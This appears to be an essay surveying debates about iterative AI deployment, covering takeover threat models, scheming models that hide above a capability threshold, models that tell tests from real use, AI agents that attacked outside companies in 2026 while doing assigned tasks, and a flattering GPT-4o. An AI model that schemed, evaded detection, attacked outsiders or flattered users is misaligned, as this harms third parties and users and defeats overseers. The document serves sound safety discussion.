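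Barak objected that this example treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over, when in reality there will be many copies of many companies' models, and some will probably act too early and get caught. If 50 copies each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance of catching at least one. But copies of the same model may all reason the same way, and if they were perfectly alike, the chance would still be 2%. Barak's objection therefore depends on how varied the models are as well as how many there are.

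Progress could also be continuous but too fast to learn from. Another commenter expected it to be so fast that an AI would take over for good before anyone had caught one taking over its own developer's data centre. The 2026 break-ins were a different kind of failure, because the agents attacked outsiders while pursuing tasks people had given them. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress might be gradual and predictable for years and then jump, for example if developers found a way to generate much better training data.

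### When a model has new options

The critics also expect the kinds of faults to change. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave people desires that led them to have children. Many people now use a newer option, birth control, to have fewer children. A model trained to be helpful might likewise do something very different once it has options that did not exist during training.

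*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, argues that most people still want children, usually their own, so the original aim has partly survived. It also suggests a way to avoid one enormous leap. Developers would first build an AI they can trust with research projects that take a person 12 months. That AI would build one that people can trust with 24-month projects, and so on, so each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor.

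The success of such a chain depends on whether errors build up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of preserving good behaviour, the whole chain has an 82% chance of doing so. At 95% per step, the chance is 36%. The essay is more optimistic, on the grounds that partly aligned models would help build better aligned ones, which would correct some errors along the way. A critic in the comments replied that somebody would still have to judge whether the models' alignment research was any good, and that people lacked that ability in the first place.

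A model that behaves well when people can stop it may also behave differently when they cannot. In an online supplement to their book, which a commenter reproduced under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing your co-worker Bob as mock dictator of your town before deciding whether to make him dictator of your country. If he behaves well while his neighbours are watching and can throw him out, that tells you little about what he would do if he had an army.

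Barak answered that there would be many generations of Bob, starting as interns and getting more responsible jobs over time. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other things, which he found highly unlikely. Another participant agreed that mistakes would have very different consequences after the critical point but thought the situations before and after it might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair point about machines in general, but AI models can often tell a test from real use and could behave differently as a result.

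In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, which is mildly encouraging. But the model had no prospect of escaping human control, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

Another commenter explained why this problem is hard to study. Suppose scheming models can reliably avoid detection above a capability level X, and can take over at a much higher level Y. Researchers can catch schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may be unlike the ones they miss. When a fix seems to work near X, researchers cannot tell whether it stopped the scheming or taught the model to hide it better.

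Barak agreed that scheming was among the harder things to study, but he thought researchers could still learn useful lessons about it from current models, even if the lesson was that the problem was getting worse. The higher X is, the more time researchers have to learn them. Pachocki warned that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, which suggests they may be approaching X.

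Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' minds. One critic wanted models to score almost perfectly on safety tests within their abilities, without deleting people's code, lying in their reasoning or contributing to psychosis. Only the best models in Gray Swan's cheating test come close to this standard. Another commenter warned against it, because developers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will count every reduction as progress, even when the rate falls because the failures are better hidden.

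### From chat assistants to a far more capable answerer

A developer could try to avoid many of these dangers by building a system that only answers questions. Such a system could not break into a company or delete anyone's files. Hundreds of millions of people have used chat assistants this way since late 2022, so developers have a lot of experience to draw on.

Some of the evidence from current models is encouraging. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, says that most current language models seem pretty well aligned. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models that learned to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. Chat assistants therefore give good evidence that models can understand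 what people want and apply that understanding to new subjects. People have long worried that a powerful AI would cause a disaster by taking requests too literally, and this evidence makes that less likely.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a similar argument about Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Decades ago, people might have been alarmed to hear that everyone would rely on an AI for directions, yet nobody worries that copies of Siri will conspire to send us the wrong way. The example shows that relying on a system is not dangerous in itself. But Siri cannot plan a conspiracy, so its harmlessness is not evidence about systems that can plan one.

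The harm chat assistants can do has also been limited in a way that may not hold for their successors. Barak wrote that the worst a malicious user could get from a chat model was information already online, such as how to make methamphetamine. A far more capable system would be valuable because it could tell people things they could not find elsewhere. Some of these things could be dangerous, and people's safe use of weaker systems is poor evidence that they would use this knowledge safely.

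Wentworth describes how such a system could cause a disaster without malice on anyone's part. Someone asks it to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works, the user publishes it, and the world gets clean power. Nobody thinks to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The system would have answered yes, but without the question it doesn't mention the danger. Users are satisfied, so the developer gets no complaints to learn from until somebody builds the bomb.

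Wentworth argues that training the system to volunteer such warnings may not work, because people may be unable to judge whether the warnings are true. His example is a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which looks to the lord like a strange ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord does not know enough to tell which is right, and to test the first answer he would have to mix explosives himself, following instructions from an AI that he may not be able to trust.

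Christiano is more optimistic, since in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than producing one. A small, careful trial might well settle the gunpowder question, but it would not help evaluate advice whose effects take decades to appear.

Most experience with chat assistants comes from questions whose answers someone can check. A programmer can run the code, and a pharmacist can recognise bad advice about a missed dose. Suppose an assistant has answered a billion questions, and experts could check all but a million of the answers. Even if every answer they could check was correct, we would learn very little about the other million, and those questions may be the most like the ones people will ask a more capable system.

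Training can make this worse if graders reward answers they cannot properly judge. A commenter on the same reply to the book recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, which was easier than holding it, and the human graders could not tell the difference. A model that answers questions could similarly learn to produce convincing arguments instead of correct ones. Wentworth, quoting Christiano, points out that trial and error works very well for finding ways to persuade people but much less well for finding ways to help them work out what is true. Claude users already gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

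Developers can reduce this problem by asking the system questions whose answers they know but it does not, such as hard forecasts about events after its training data ends. This would show whether the system can be trusted on some questions that people could not answer themselves, but not how it behaves when a false answer would help it achieve something, because ordinary chats with weak assistants rarely offer that opportunity.

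A system that only answers questions can also affect the world through the people who believe it. For example, Claude users sent messages they regretted. A far better adviser would have more influence, because people would have good reasons to follow its advice.

### How release can speed up a race

Release may also do harm even if every lesson carries over perfectly. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, argued that a chatbot that is harmless in itself can still do harm by "burning timeline", which means using up the time left before AI becomes dangerous. The forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of 20 to learn to control it, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

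He also thought that OpenAI's practice did not match its argument for gradual change. A company that wanted society to adjust would wait until people had adapted to one model and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. But ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 came out within a few months of one another.

Alexander then gave the best arguments he could think of for OpenAI's speed. One was that careful companies should stay ahead now and use up their lead later, when the models are more dangerous and more worth studying. He doubted that anyone could keep such a lead, because rivals had produced comparable models within months of OpenAI's. He was right at least up to 2026, when Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

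Another argument is that fast research now will use up the easy improvements. Later progress would then depend on building larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide, so people would have longer to study AI only slightly smarter than they are. METR found that AI was nearly doubling the pace of improvement at Anthropic, which suggests that developers were still finding plenty of improvements besides larger computers in late 2026.

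The last argument is that a frightening incident could warn people early enough for a serious response. This partly came true when OpenAI became more cautious after the 2026 break-ins. Alexander worried that all three arguments relied on companies becoming far more responsible once the stakes were higher. Despite its added caution, OpenAI continued to work towards AI that improves AI.

It is hard to know how much public release contributed to the AI race. A commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, shared by Akash, wrote that ChatGPT had given investors a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI. The commenter added that a Peking University professor had recently told a Chinese Communist Party conference that China should go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. But Alexander's evidence that Google, Facebook and Anthropic soon had comparable language models suggests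 that competition would have grown anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with less money.

The argument that releases encourage a race between developers is weaker for a model no better than those already on sale, because rivals learn little from it. The argument is strongest for the first public demonstration of a new ability. Developers could also learn the most from users at that point, so they cannot easily get those lessons without encouraging the race.

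Soares denied that new models were necessary to keep learning. He thought that if companies stopped making AI more capable, researchers would still have many years of alignment work, such as understanding how existing models work internally. He suspected that continuous deployment was partly an excuse to keep doing the enjoyable work of making AI more powerful. Alexander reported that alignment researchers already had plenty of work to do with existing models, although they could probably do better work with more advanced ones.

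### Users as test subjects

A company that releases a product partly to discover what is wrong with it is experimenting on its users. In a medical trial, researchers normally have to explain the known risks and get each volunteer's consent. Chatbot users accept terms of service, but most probably think they are getting a finished product. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on some users before releasing it to everyone, including people in crisis.

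Better information would help only to a limited extent, because a company can warn people only about the risks it knows of, and iterative deployment is supposed to reveal the others. Users can stop using a chatbot that worries them, but the companies that AI agents broke into in 2026 had no such choice, and nobody would have one if a much more powerful system caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI's 2023 plan called for "public consultation for major decisions". Soares agreed that everyone's wishes should count in deciding where superintelligence takes the future, but he found the promise too vague to endorse. He did not want the public to vote on each step, and he thought it would be reckless to share access to early AGI widely. He observed that anyone who looked at public information could already see that a small group of engineers was about to gamble with everybody's fate, but knowing about the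 gamble is not the same as agreeing to it.

One defence of release is that people accept similar risks from other products. Airline passengers benefited from improvements that followed investigations of earlier crashes, and chatbot users benefit when earlier users discover faults. This defence is reasonable when the benefits are large and a failure harms few people, but much less convincing when the harm falls on people who never used the product or could be irreversible.

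Companies could also ask for volunteers, as OpenAI promised to do in some cases after the GPT-4o update. Volunteers can give more meaningful consent, but people who sign up to test software are probably more confident and better informed than the public. A developer would learn less from them about how its model responds to a lonely teenager or someone with a delusion. Those users are also the least able to weigh the risks. Running a new model on old conversations avoids much of this conflict, since no user receives the answers.
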